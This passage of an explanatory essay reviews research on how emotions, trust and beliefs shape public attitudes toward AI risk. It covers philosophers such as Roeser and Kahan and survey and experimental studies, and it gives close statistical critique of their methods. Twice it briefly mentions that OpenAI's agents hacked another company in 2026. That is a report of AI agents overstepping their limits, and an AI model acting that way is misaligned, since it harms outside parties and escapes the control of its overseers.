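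The first premise also covers irreversibility. Traffic kills a few people at a time, which gives a city the chance to improve its roads. A nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun, and the consequences could be disastrous for generations. Roeser thinks the two risks can differ morally even if probability times harm is about the same.

The third premise is the most disputable. On this account, an emotion is an inseparable combination of a feeling and a judgement. Someone who feels guilty has pangs of guilt and believes she did something wrong. Roeser's main evidence comes from Damasio's patients, who no longer felt emotions after brain damage. They scored as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew in the abstract that people shouldn't lie or steal. But they became rude and inconsiderate, and in a laboratory gambling game they took risks that other people found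 unacceptable.

This is good evidence that people need some emotions to behave well, but weaker evidence that they need indignation to see that a risk is unfair. A committee could calmly check a proposed nuclear plant against each moral consideration on Roeser's list. Roeser could reply that the committee would have no list if people hadn't first felt that something was wrong, and that a new technology may raise a problem that isn't on it.

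The psychologist Joshua Greene found that people use more emotional parts of the brain when they judge by respect for persons, and more rational parts when they weigh total costs and benefits. He and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that weighing costs and benefits is the better way to judge. Roeser accepts the finding but thinks it reveals a limit of cost-benefit analysis, since someone who judges without emotion may fail to respect people. Brain scans can't settle this disagreement, because they show where in the brain a judgement happens, not whether it is correct.

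Roeser thinks governments usually go wrong by either ignoring people's emotions or simply obeying them. Dutch officials did both with a plan to store carbon dioxide underground. Experts told worried residents of Barendrecht that there was no risk, and the residents' concerns were dismissed as irrational. After strong resistance, the government moved the plan to Groningen, a much less densely populated province. People there asked why they should accept something that others had refused, and politicians dropped the plan before anyone had properly debated it.

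Roeser instead wants people to discuss the concerns behind their emotions. The Groningen question was about fairness, and the government could have tried to answer it, perhaps by explaining why the site was safer or by offering something in return. She thinks it reasonable to assume that both sides would compromise more if they felt taken seriously, but this is only a prediction. Roeser and Steinert want emotions and values considered earlier, while universities and companies are still developing a technology.

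Experts have emotions about technology too. Roeser cites a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures and materials. She thinks scientists should take such worries seriously. She also warns that enthusiasm for their own inventions can bias them, and suggests that they imagine themselves as possible victims.

### Kahan's argument

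The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), also defends emotions, but he starts from the fact that people with different values fear different things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People care about which values a law expresses, as well as about what it does for their welfare.
2. Through emotion, a person perceives whether tolerating or restricting a dangerous activity would fit her cultural values.
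3. Experts on the size of risks have no special insight into which values the law should express.
4. Therefore, the law should at least sometimes give weight to people's emotions about risk.

Kahan applies this view to the evidence that vivid events distort judgement. After a school shooting, people with egalitarian values picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. People with individualist values think of the staff, who couldn't legally bring guns to school, and become more worried about gun control. The event is equally vivid for both groups, so vividness alone can't explain why they fear different things.

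He also ran an experiment on nanotechnology with Slovic and others. If people use feelings as a substitute for information, they should rely on feelings less as they learn more, but if feelings express values, people should rely on them more, because they have to know something about a technology before they can tell what it stands for. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had a larger effect on the opinions of people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and of people who received information before giving their views.

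Kahan is right that this doesn't settle the matter. The result counts against the idea that people use feelings only when they lack information. But people may use what they learn to defend the feeling they started with, in which case information would strengthen a bias.

His theory awkwardly implies that people's values shape their beliefs about facts. On his account, egalitarians are quicker to believe that nuclear power is dangerous because this fits their disapproval of commerce that makes some people much richer than others. Their disapproval may deserve consideration, but it doesn't affect whether a reactor will leak. Sunstein has called such popular mistakes blunders. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) reply that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing people's perceptions as failures of reasoning. A government could respect people's values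 and still get the facts right by listening to what egalitarians say about inequality while relying on engineers for the probability of a leak.

### Repugnance and prejudice

In his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance", the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning partly on the grounds that a strong emotion, revulsion, can be a moral insight. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thought that in crucial cases, such as incest and cannibalism, revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words, and he believed cloning was another such case.

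Critics answered that many people once felt the same revulsion, just as surely, at homosexuality and at marriages between black and white people. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is among these critics, although Kahan takes from her the idea that emotions are judgements of value. She argues that anger at least includes a claim that someone has done wrong, which other people can examine, whereas disgust is about contamination and is a poor basis for law.

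Fear can also conceal a prejudice. Kahan asks whether a patient is entitled to know that her surgeon has HIV. She clearly seems to be if she only wants to compare the risks of different treatments, but some people who fear infection by a surgeon calmly accept many larger risks of the same operation. Kahan links their fear to a hierarchical outlook that condemns the groups they associate with AIDS. He thinks treating emotions as judgements makes such prejudice easier to challenge, because people can then ask whether the value behind the fear is a good one, which can't be settled with infection statistics.

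Roeser accepts that fear and disgust are less reliable than sympathy or indignation, since they may come from phobias or false information. But she thinks that uncanny feelings about clones, cyborgs or people with brain implants can alert us to a real question, such as what we would owe them. She treats disgust as a warning sign that people should reflect on before acting, which gives it a much smaller role than Kass did. People may be right to be revolted by something even if they can't explain why, but their revulsion alone doesn't give others a reason to forbid it.

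### When emotions conflict

In *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, a reply to Kahan, Huang (2008) points out that emotions about a risk vary with the person, the time and the situation. They can vary in such complex ways that people dispute whether the government should regulate the risk at all. One person can also have conflicting emotions, as when she hopes that AI will cure her illness but fears what else it might do.

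Disagreement alone doesn't show that emotions are worthless as evidence, since courts still listen to witnesses who disagree about a car crash. But courts can check testimony against skid marks and photographs, and there is no similar independent record for checking moral emotions. Roeser thinks that people can use some emotions to correct other emotions, for instance by using sympathy to see how a policy looks to those it would harm, and that novels can train this ability. This may make people less selfish, but two people who sympathise with everyone involved can still disagree about what is fair.

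Kahan looks for policies that groups with different values can each see as their own. He says tradable pollution permits helped rival groups agree on how to clean the air. Individualists, for example, could accept the permits because trading them creates a market. Presenting nuclear power as a way to limit global warming made individualists more open to evidence about the climate, and egalitarians more open to evidence that nuclear energy can be safe.

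That only works if such a policy exists. When one group wants a technology as soon as possible and another wants it never to exist, a compromise may satisfy neither, and a vote or a court has to decide. Kahan concedes that no set of procedures can guarantee a just result.

### Checking an emotion against the facts

An emotion can combine a sound value with a false belief. Parents who are furious because they believe a company poisoned their water are right that nobody should poison children, but they have no grounds for complaint against the company if the water is clean.

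Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, found that people are often very sure of false beliefs about danger. Participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, instead of the expected 99%. In the same experiment, 30% gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was more common. Publicity may have contributed, since two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

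Experts can be overconfident too, especially when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

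Roeser agrees that facts should correct emotions that rest on factual mistakes. Some fears persist anyway, as the fear of flying often does, so she recommends presenting the facts in an emotionally accessible way. But an emotion can be misplaced even when someone has the facts right, if the moral rule behind it doesn't apply. Sunstein (2010) argues in *Moral Heuristics and Risk* that everyday morality consists largely of simple rules that usually work but go wrong when people treat them as universal.

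"Never put others at risk without their consent" would be such a rule. It forbids what the owners of the chemical plant do, but it also forbids driving past a pedestrian. Most people accept driving because the risk to each pedestrian is small, because pedestrians also benefit from roads, and because many of them drive too. So the lack of consent is not enough to justify anger at AI companies. The anger would be better justified if the possible harm were very large or irreversible, or if the companies kept most of the gains.

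People can check some of the judgements behind anger about AI without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They can find out who decided to build a system, whether the public had any say and who profits from it. But people who are angry about the risk also assume that it is real, which is much harder to check.

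## The view that people weigh benefits, risks and trust

Hardly anyone can check for themselves how dangerous AI is. Some researchers think people instead form opinions by roughly weighing the benefits they expect, the risks and their trust in whoever is in charge, and that their feelings mostly reflect the result. A patient whose hospital wants AI to read her scans may expect a faster diagnosis, worry about mistakes, and trust her doctor to catch them. If she is mildly hopeful, her hope reflects these three beliefs, and it should fade if she learns that no doctor will look at the scans.

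On this view, people's attitudes toward AI follow from their beliefs in a way that others can understand, even if those beliefs are wrong and people don't explicitly calculate benefits and risks. This explains why Americans told CBS News that they wanted AI slowed down but hoped it would bring medical breakthroughs, since a person can expect large benefits and large risks from the same technology. It also implies that a person's overall opinion of AI should be predictable from how risky and how useful she thinks it is.

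### How Germans and AI researchers rated 71 possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, using 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They analysed answers from 1,100 members of the German public, recruited by a survey company to resemble the population, and from 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly drawn statements, saying how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would see it as positive or negative if it came true. *AI & Society* published a peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026.

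The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. These are the averages for all the statements and for five of them, with the public's rating before the experts':

| What AI does | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 statements | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −5 / 15 | −20 / −4 |
| Carries out medical diagnoses | 47 / 79 | 21 / 5 | 32 / 54 | 16 / 61 |
| Is more intelligent than humans | 18 / −6 | 49 / 16 | 5 / 12 | −22 / −4 |
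| Administers justice | −29 / −6 | 65 / 40 | −26 / 22 | −43 / −12 |
| Helps criminals who misuse it | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −27 / −62 | −66 / −92 |
| Destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |

On average, the public expected more risk and less benefit than the experts, and took a more negative view overall. Even the experts' average value rating was slightly below zero, but this depends on which statements the researchers chose, many of which describe something bad. The difference between the groups is more informative because both rated the same statements.

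To find out how people combined risk and benefit, the researchers used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from the others. They first averaged each person's ratings across the statements she saw. In points on the same scale, the results were:

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Each weight is the change in value that goes with a one-point change in risk or benefit when the other stays the same. If the public saw AI as 10 points riskier, the equation would predict a value 3.6 points lower, and about 5 extra points of benefit would offset that. For the experts, the drop would be 2 points, and 3 extra points of benefit would offset it. The public therefore gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk, and the experts gave it about three times as much. The equations account for 82% of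 the variation in value among the public and 55% among the experts.

The statement closest to advanced AI is that AI is more intelligent than humans. The public rated its risk at 49 and its benefit at 5. Risk lowers the predicted value by 17.7 points and benefit raises it by 3.4. The equation predicts −18, and the public's actual rating was −22. For the experts, risk lowers the value by only 3.1 points and benefit raises it by 7.4. The prediction is −6, and their actual average was −4. Both predictions are close, but the equations describe people's averages over many statements and will be less accurate for some other statements. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the experts' average for any one statement is also imprecise.

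The public is more negative about AI than experts are, mainly because it expects more harm and less good from it. The two groups also weigh the good and the bad differently, as Petrova (2026) writes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a news report on the study, but this explains almost none of the gap in value. Putting the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives a value of −20, the same as the public's own average. The experts' lower weight on risk makes little difference because their equation also starts from a lower point.

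### Why experts expect more good and less harm

Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found a similar gap in 2024. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects in nearly every area, with a gap of about 30 points on jobs. The gap was also among the widest on medical care, schools and the economy. It was narrow in areas that depend on trust and social cohesion, where neither group was optimistic.

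Experts may expect more from AI because they know more about it. They may also have entered the field because they already liked the technology, and many of them gain from its success. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers and received usable answers from 119, and those with a favourable view of AI may have been more willing to take part.

Comparisons within the public also don't settle whether people worry about AI mainly because they know little about it. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier, and another in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. The first result would be surprising if ignorance were the main source of worry. But neither group of researchers tested whether people knew what a much more capable system would do, which is different from knowing how to use a chatbot.

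On some questions, the public and the experts clearly disagree about facts. The public thought it more likely than not that humans would be unable to control AI within ten years, rating the likelihood at 18, while the experts rated it at −24. The experts rated the likelihood that AI would improve people's health at 69, while the public rated it at 20. Someone who expects better health and continued human control has good reason to think more highly of AI than someone who expects neither, even if both care about the same things.

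### Fear of AI in six jobs

People may also judge AI by whether it suits a particular job. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) propose in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* that people imagining AI in a human occupation compare the human qualities the job needs with those they think AI could have. They predict that people will fear AI more when they think it lacks more of these qualities.

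The researchers surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight qualities: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential. Finally, they said how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

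For each person and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight qualities the person thought AI could have to the degree they considered necessary. Suppose someone thinks a good judge should score 90 for fairness and 80 for competence, and that AI could reach 70 and 85. AI then meets their requirement for competence but not for fairness. The count is crude because it treats a shortfall of 1 point the same as a shortfall of 60.

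As the researchers had predicted, people were less afraid of AI when they thought it had more of the qualities they required. But each extra quality was associated with only about a 1-point drop in fear. Someone who thought AI had everything a doctor needs would be about 8 points less afraid of an AI doctor than someone who thought it had nothing a doctor needs. The number of required qualities people saw in AI explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual fear.

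When the researchers averaged people's fear of each job in each country, the average count explained 40% of the variation, much more than the count did for individuals. Averaging across 500 people removes much of the effect of individual differences, such as a bad experience with a computer or a habit of choosing high numbers. But part of the 40% comes from differences between jobs that are similar in every country. People in all 20 countries feared AI judges the most or second most, and in 17 countries they feared AI journalists the least or second least. After the researchers accounted for such differences, the count explained 15%.

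Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 out of 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To see whether chance could produce such differences, the researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey. Depending on the job, the variance in average fear was 1.0 to 4.2 across the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 across the real ones. Chance therefore can't explain most of the variation, although people in different countries may use a 100-point scale differently.

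India's result is surprising because other surveys have often found Indians more optimistic about AI than Americans. But a person can hope that AI will make her country richer and still not want it to judge her in court. Dong and colleagues asked only about fear, which they acknowledge may have led people to report more of it.

In China, Japan and Turkey, the count didn't predict fear in the expected direction. The researchers say a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. They also found that people were typically much more afraid of AI judges than the count predicted. Defendants may want a human judge for reasons unrelated to warmth or competence, such as a belief that only a person has the right to send someone to prison.

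These results only weakly support the view that people appraise AI, since the measured appraisal accounts for little of participants' fear. The eight qualities don't cover job losses, privacy or discrimination, which people may also be weighing. The order of the questions could also have made the support look stronger than it is. Participants compared AI with human workers just before they said how afraid they were, and some may have relied on that comparison because it was fresh in their minds.

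### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

A patient can't test the software that reads her scans, so her estimate of the risk depends on how far she believes those who vouch for it. Suppose a company says that its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident. A customer thinks there is a 90% chance that the company is right, and that otherwise the chance of an accident is 1 in 10. Her own estimate is

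0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about 11 times the company's figure. If the company now announces that it has made the system a thousand times safer, and she trusts this claim exactly as much as the first one, her estimate only falls to 0.0100. Nearly all of the risk she sees comes from the possibility that the company is wrong. It would do more to reassure her by letting outsiders test the system, which may be part of why 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll.

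Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist, has spent much of his career studying how people use trust to judge risks. In 2000 he and George Cvetkovich reported that people who trusted the authorities in charge of a hazard judged it less risky and more beneficial, but that trust made little difference when people knew the hazard well. Siegrist's results on Swiss attitudes to gene technology fitted a model in which people who trust the institutions using the technology expect more benefit and less risk from it, and accept it for that reason.

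Siegrist and Timothy Earle later distinguished confidence, which comes from past performance, from trust, which comes from believing that the people in charge share one's values. Airline passengers, for example, have confidence in planes because they rarely crash. Advanced AI has no comparable safety record, so people have little basis for confidence and must rely more on what they think its developers care about. Someone who believes that a company puts profit first has a reason to doubt its assurances, even if she knows nothing about how its systems work.

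In Pew's 2024 survey, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each of these doubts, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people trust those who control it much more. Pew did this survey before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, and it doesn't show how much people trust any particular company.

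Trust also depends on who is using AI and for what. According to research that Brauner and colleagues cite, people trust AI more in lifestyle apps than when companies or governments use it. This makes sense if people are judging whoever uses the AI as well as the technology. Someone wrongly accused of fraud by a government system can't opt out of it the way she could delete an app that gives bad advice.

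### Supporting AI without trusting it

People often support uses of AI that they don't trust. Dolan (2023), in *The "trust paradox" of AI*, describes an October 2022 survey in which Sarah Kreps, Julie George and colleagues asked 1,008 Americans about AI in armed drones, police surveillance, self-driving cars, surgery and social media moderation. The researchers varied each system's features, such as how much it could decide without a human, to see which features people preferred. Support was often higher than trust, and the gap was largest for police surveillance.

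The researchers attribute this to several beliefs that can make up for a lack of trust. Some people thought that the benefits outweighed the risks or that AI would make the work more efficient. Others expected later versions to be more trustworthy, or feared missing out if they didn't adopt the technology. Participants also preferred systems in which both humans and machines could make decisions over systems controlled entirely by either one, perhaps because they wanted the machine's help but also someone who could correct it.

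The gap between support and trust is hard to interpret because a point may mean something different on each scale. A person who rates her support for a system at 4 and her trust in it at 3 doesn't necessarily support it more than she trusts it. Comparing the gap across different uses of AI avoids part of this problem. If people answer the same questions about police surveillance and social media, and the gap is wider for police surveillance, something other than trust must affect support for at least one of them.

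People may also have formed their opinion first and found reasons for it afterward. Someone who supports AI surveillance because she fears crime might say she supports it because future versions will be more trustworthy. And the survey took place a month before ChatGPT was released, when most participants had little experience of anything like it.

### Whether the ratings show weighing at all

The German survey fits the idea that people weigh risks and benefits, but it also fits the affect heuristic, in which people judge both by a single feeling. Suppose the value people give AI matches this feeling, and their ratings of risk and benefit also reflect it, each with some random error. A regression would still give risk a negative weight and benefit a positive one, even though nobody weighed them, because each rating contains some information about the feeling that the other lacks. The rating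 with less error would get the larger weight. The experts' low weight on risk might then mean only that their risk ratings reflected their feelings less accurately.

The one-feeling model predicts that, if the errors are independent, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with value. The published correlations fit this prediction closely. For the public, the predicted correlation is −0.75 × 0.87 = −0.65, and the actual one is −0.64. For the experts, the predicted correlation is −0.42 × 0.71 = −0.30, and the actual one is also −0.30. If people weighed separate beliefs about risk and benefit, the predicted and actual correlations would match this closely only by coincidence.

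This counts against the simplest version of weighing, but it doesn't show that a feeling produced the ratings. A general opinion that AI is good or bad would have the same effect, even if it was reached through careful thought. The random draw of statements could also contribute, since someone who got mostly gloomy ones would report more risk, less benefit and lower value. The experts' correlation is also imprecise because there were only 119 of them.

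A regression on a single survey cannot show which attitude came first. People may dislike AI because it seems risky, or call it risky because they dislike it, and the same regression would fit both cases. The same problem applies to trust. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, who studied attitudes to genetically modified food, suggested that people may trust a regulator because it seems to share their existing opinion.

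People also answered quickly. The median member of the public finished the German survey in 9.8 minutes and gave five ratings for each of 15 statements. That is less than eight seconds per rating, even if the other questions took no time, and not much more than the 5.2 seconds that Finucane and colleagues allowed students under time pressure. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as affective evaluations and say little is known about the motives behind them.

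Some answers are hard to interpret as considered views. People were told to assume that each statement had come true when they rated its value. Yet the public rated AI destroying humanity at −43 on average, less negative than AI making political decisions, at −50. Some people may have found extinction too remote to take seriously, or clicked through without reading. The ratings of more familiar uses make more sense. People preferred AI that diagnoses illness to AI that administers justice, and they thought the diagnoses would be safer and more useful. The survey is therefore better evidence of how Germans judge AI in a hospital or a court than of how they judge a danger to everyone.

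## Whether emotion causes attitudes to AI or follows from them

A woman who fears advanced AI and wants it slowed down may hold that opinion because she is afraid, or because she believes AI could do great harm, a belief that may also explain her fear. If fear is the cause, calming her down should make her more willing to accept AI even if she learns nothing new about it. If the belief is the cause, calming her down won't change her opinion, but convincing her that AI is safer than she thought should make her less afraid and more accepting.

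An experiment could test whether emotion causes attitudes to AI or follows from them. Researchers could show some participants a frightening film about something unrelated, such as a mountain rescue, and then ask all participants about AI. If emotion causes attitudes, those who saw the film should accept AI less. If feelings follow from beliefs, the film should make no difference, but new information about AI should change feelings and acceptance together. If emotions carry moral judgements, as some think, anger at AI companies should also ease when the public gets a say in what they build, even if the risk stays the same.

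Emotion and attitudes to AI can also influence each other. Someone may become afraid after reading about an AI accident, notice more bad news because she is afraid, and come to think AI is even riskier.

### Why surveys can't settle the question

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Participants reported their fear of it, their general feelings about it, the good and bad consequences they expected, and their attitudes toward AI. The researchers then fitted a statistical model on the assumption that feelings shape the consequences people expect, and that those expectations shape attitudes.

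The trouble is that other orders predict the same correlations. If feelings affect attitudes only through beliefs, and the relationships are linear, then

correlation of feelings and attitudes = (correlation of feelings and beliefs) × (correlation of beliefs and attitudes)

The same equation holds if attitudes shape beliefs and beliefs shape feelings, or if beliefs shape both attitudes and feelings, so this survey, like the German one, can't show which came first.

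In this survey, general feelings had a correlation of 0.62 with expected good consequences, which had a correlation of 0.58 with attitudes. If feelings and attitudes were related only through expected consequences, their correlation would be about 0.36, the product of the two, but it was 0.57. Random error in the answers may explain part of the gap. Feelings may also affect attitudes directly, attitudes may affect feelings, or the questions may overlap. One question about feelings asked whether the singularity made people feel good, and one about attitudes asked them to place AI on a scale from bad to good. Someone could easily treat these as the same question.

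The results for fear are even harder to interpret. People who were more afraid had more negative attitudes toward AI, with a correlation of −0.30. Yet in the model, the total effect of fear on attitudes was positive, at 0.317. This is possible because the model compares people whose general feelings are equally good or bad, and fear and general feelings overlapped a lot (−0.58). An ordinary regression on the published correlations gives fear a weight of about

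(−0.30 + 0.57 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.58²) = 0.05

Once a person's general feelings are known, her fear adds almost no information about her attitude. The model's estimate is larger partly because it also corrects for random error in the answers. The result doesn't imply that frightening people would make them like AI, and Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish causes.

A larger sample doesn't settle whether emotion causes attitudes to AI or follows from them. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, asked 1,151 adults to respond to 63 statements grouped into nine scales. Some scales measured particular worries, such as losing one's job to AI, being watched or controlled through it, or seeing machines rebel, while two measured confidence with technology and interest in learning about AI. The best predictors of general anxiety about AI were worry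 about surveillance and misuse, and the sense that society overlooks AI's risks. People might be anxious because they think society overlooks the risks, or anxiety might make them quicker to think so.

People who used AI were also somewhat more anxious than people who didn't. On three of the scales, the group averages differed by 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen user would be more anxious than a randomly chosen non-user about 58% of the time. Using AI may make people anxious because they see what it can do. But people who already worry about their jobs may start using it to keep up.

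Personality is slightly better evidence, since a person's opinion of AI is unlikely to have made them neurotic. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a June 2023 study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults, some of them straight after at least ten minutes with a chatbot. People who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably. But Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, found no clear link between neuroticism and attitudes toward AI among 298 Americans. Even a reliable link wouldn't show that emotion causes these attitudes, because neurotic people may expect worse consequences from most things.

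### Attitude scales that already include feelings

Stein and colleagues measured attitudes with their own questionnaire, ATTARI-12. Four of its twelve statements are about what people think of AI, four about how they feel about it and four about how they would behave toward it. Half of the statements are favourable and half unfavourable, so any tendency to agree with statements regardless of content mostly cancels out. They combined all twelve answers into one score.

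This makes sense if the aim is to measure whether someone likes AI. But it causes a problem for anyone who wants to know whether feelings affect attitudes, because the feelings are already part of the attitude score. Imagine that thoughts, feelings and behaviour had nothing to do with each other and varied equally from person to person. The feelings part would still have a correlation of

1/√3 = 0.58

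with the total. If a separate fear questionnaire had a correlation of −0.6 with the feelings part and none with the other two, it would have one of −0.35 with the total. A researcher could report that frightened people have worse attitudes toward AI when she had really found only that frightened people say they have bad feelings about it.

Stein and colleagues relied on this overlap when they predicted that people with psychopathic traits would score higher, partly because such people feel less fear and the questionnaire asks about emotional reactions. The data didn't support this prediction.

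In practice, the three parts are closely related. Treating thoughts and feelings as separate dimensions didn't make the researchers' model fit the answers better, and a single general attitude accounted for 79% of the variance that the answers shared. Most of the rest came from whether a statement was worded negatively. Researchers can reduce the overlap by leaving out the four statements about feelings, or by asking about a specific policy instead, but people's thoughts and feelings about AI will still be hard to separate.

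### Experiments with headlines and articles

Random assignment removes the doubt about whether the emotion or the attitude came first. If a coin toss decides who reads an alarming article, later differences between readers and non-readers must come from the article or from chance.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

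The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the headlines had any effect, that many tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

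The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the headlines would make people less worried about immediate harms, and they didn't consistently do so. A few headlines can shift beliefs about AI a little, but participants still rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. The second experiment also included questions about feelings and support for AI policies, but the article reports only the effects on beliefs about risk, so it's unclear whether readers became more afraid or more willing to restrict AI.

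Policy views were among the outcomes that Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, examined with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, for instance by making buildings more efficient. Others read that it uses huge amounts of electricity, and a control group read nothing. These are the differences from the control group, in points. The scales for the environment and for regulation ran from −100 to 100:

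| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Beliefs moved much more than support for regulation. The 4.2-point drop in support for regulation was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point rise was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. They used it because they had predicted the direction of the change. The fall in support for subsidies also depended on which other variables they took into account.

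Support for regulation changed about a fifth as much as belief did after either text (4.2/20.5 and 5.4/29.4), as one would expect if people's beliefs about the environment determined how much regulation they wanted. But for subsidies, the ratio was 0.75 after the positive text and 0.21 after the negative one. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is also the purpose of the subsidy, so readers seem to have responded to a specific reason and not just to a better general impression of AI.

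People who read the negative text also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, although the text was about the environment. This result looks more like the spread of a general feeling. It resembles Finucane and colleagues' finding that reading only about the risks of nuclear power changed the benefits people saw in it. However, readers might also have reasoned that companies that don't care how much electricity they use won't be careful about other dangers.

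The text had much the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. If trust matters as much as some researchers think, we might expect people to believe the scientist more, but they may have trusted both about equally or paid no attention to the name.

People can change their beliefs without acting on them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who want the public to demand regulation, suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

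If they are right, trying to win support for regulation by frightening people with extinction could backfire. But their message test doesn't show that fear of death is the reason. Another possible reason is that job losses seem more likely than extinction, as immediate harms did to participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The message test also took place before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, an incident that may have made a loss of control easier to imagine.

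### Experience with a chatbot

People can also learn about AI by using it. According to *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments*, people who talked to a chatbot became less afraid of it, enjoyed it more and took a more realistic view of what it could do. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

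This fits the idea that feelings follow from beliefs, since fear fell mainly where people had learned something relevant. People learn little about how a superintelligent system would behave from an afternoon with a chatbot. But people also get used to things that once scared them, such as a neighbour's large dog, without working out how dangerous they are. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to let some people use a chatbot that is less safe than they had expected. If familiarity is what calms people, these users' fear should still fall.

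### What mediation analysis can show

Researchers often want to know whether a message changed people's policy views by making them afraid. They usually answer this with mediation analysis, which has two steps. They first estimate *a*, how much the message changed fear. Then they estimate *b*, how much more people support the policy for each extra point of fear, comparing people who saw the same message. The part of the message's effect that supposedly went through fear is

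indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Participants are randomly assigned to see the message, so *a* is a causal effect. But their fear is not randomly assigned, so *b* is a correlation and has all the problems of the surveys above.

This can make fear appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a news story raises readers' estimates of the risk by 1 point on average. Each extra point of estimated risk makes a reader 1 point more afraid and 1 point more supportive of regulation, but her fear does not affect her support. If readers' risk estimates vary as much as the part of their fear that comes from unrelated causes, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. The analysis would then attribute half of the story's effect to fear, when the true share is zero. Controlling for readers' risk estimates would correct this error only if the researchers had measured them accurately.

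An indirect effect can be statistically significant but very small, as in an experiment on gun control. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) compared text about individual cases with text about general patterns. The individual cases made people feel worse, and people who felt worse supported gun control slightly more. The estimated indirect effect of the text on support, through emotion, was statistically significant but only 0.013 points, and the text had no significant overall effect on support.

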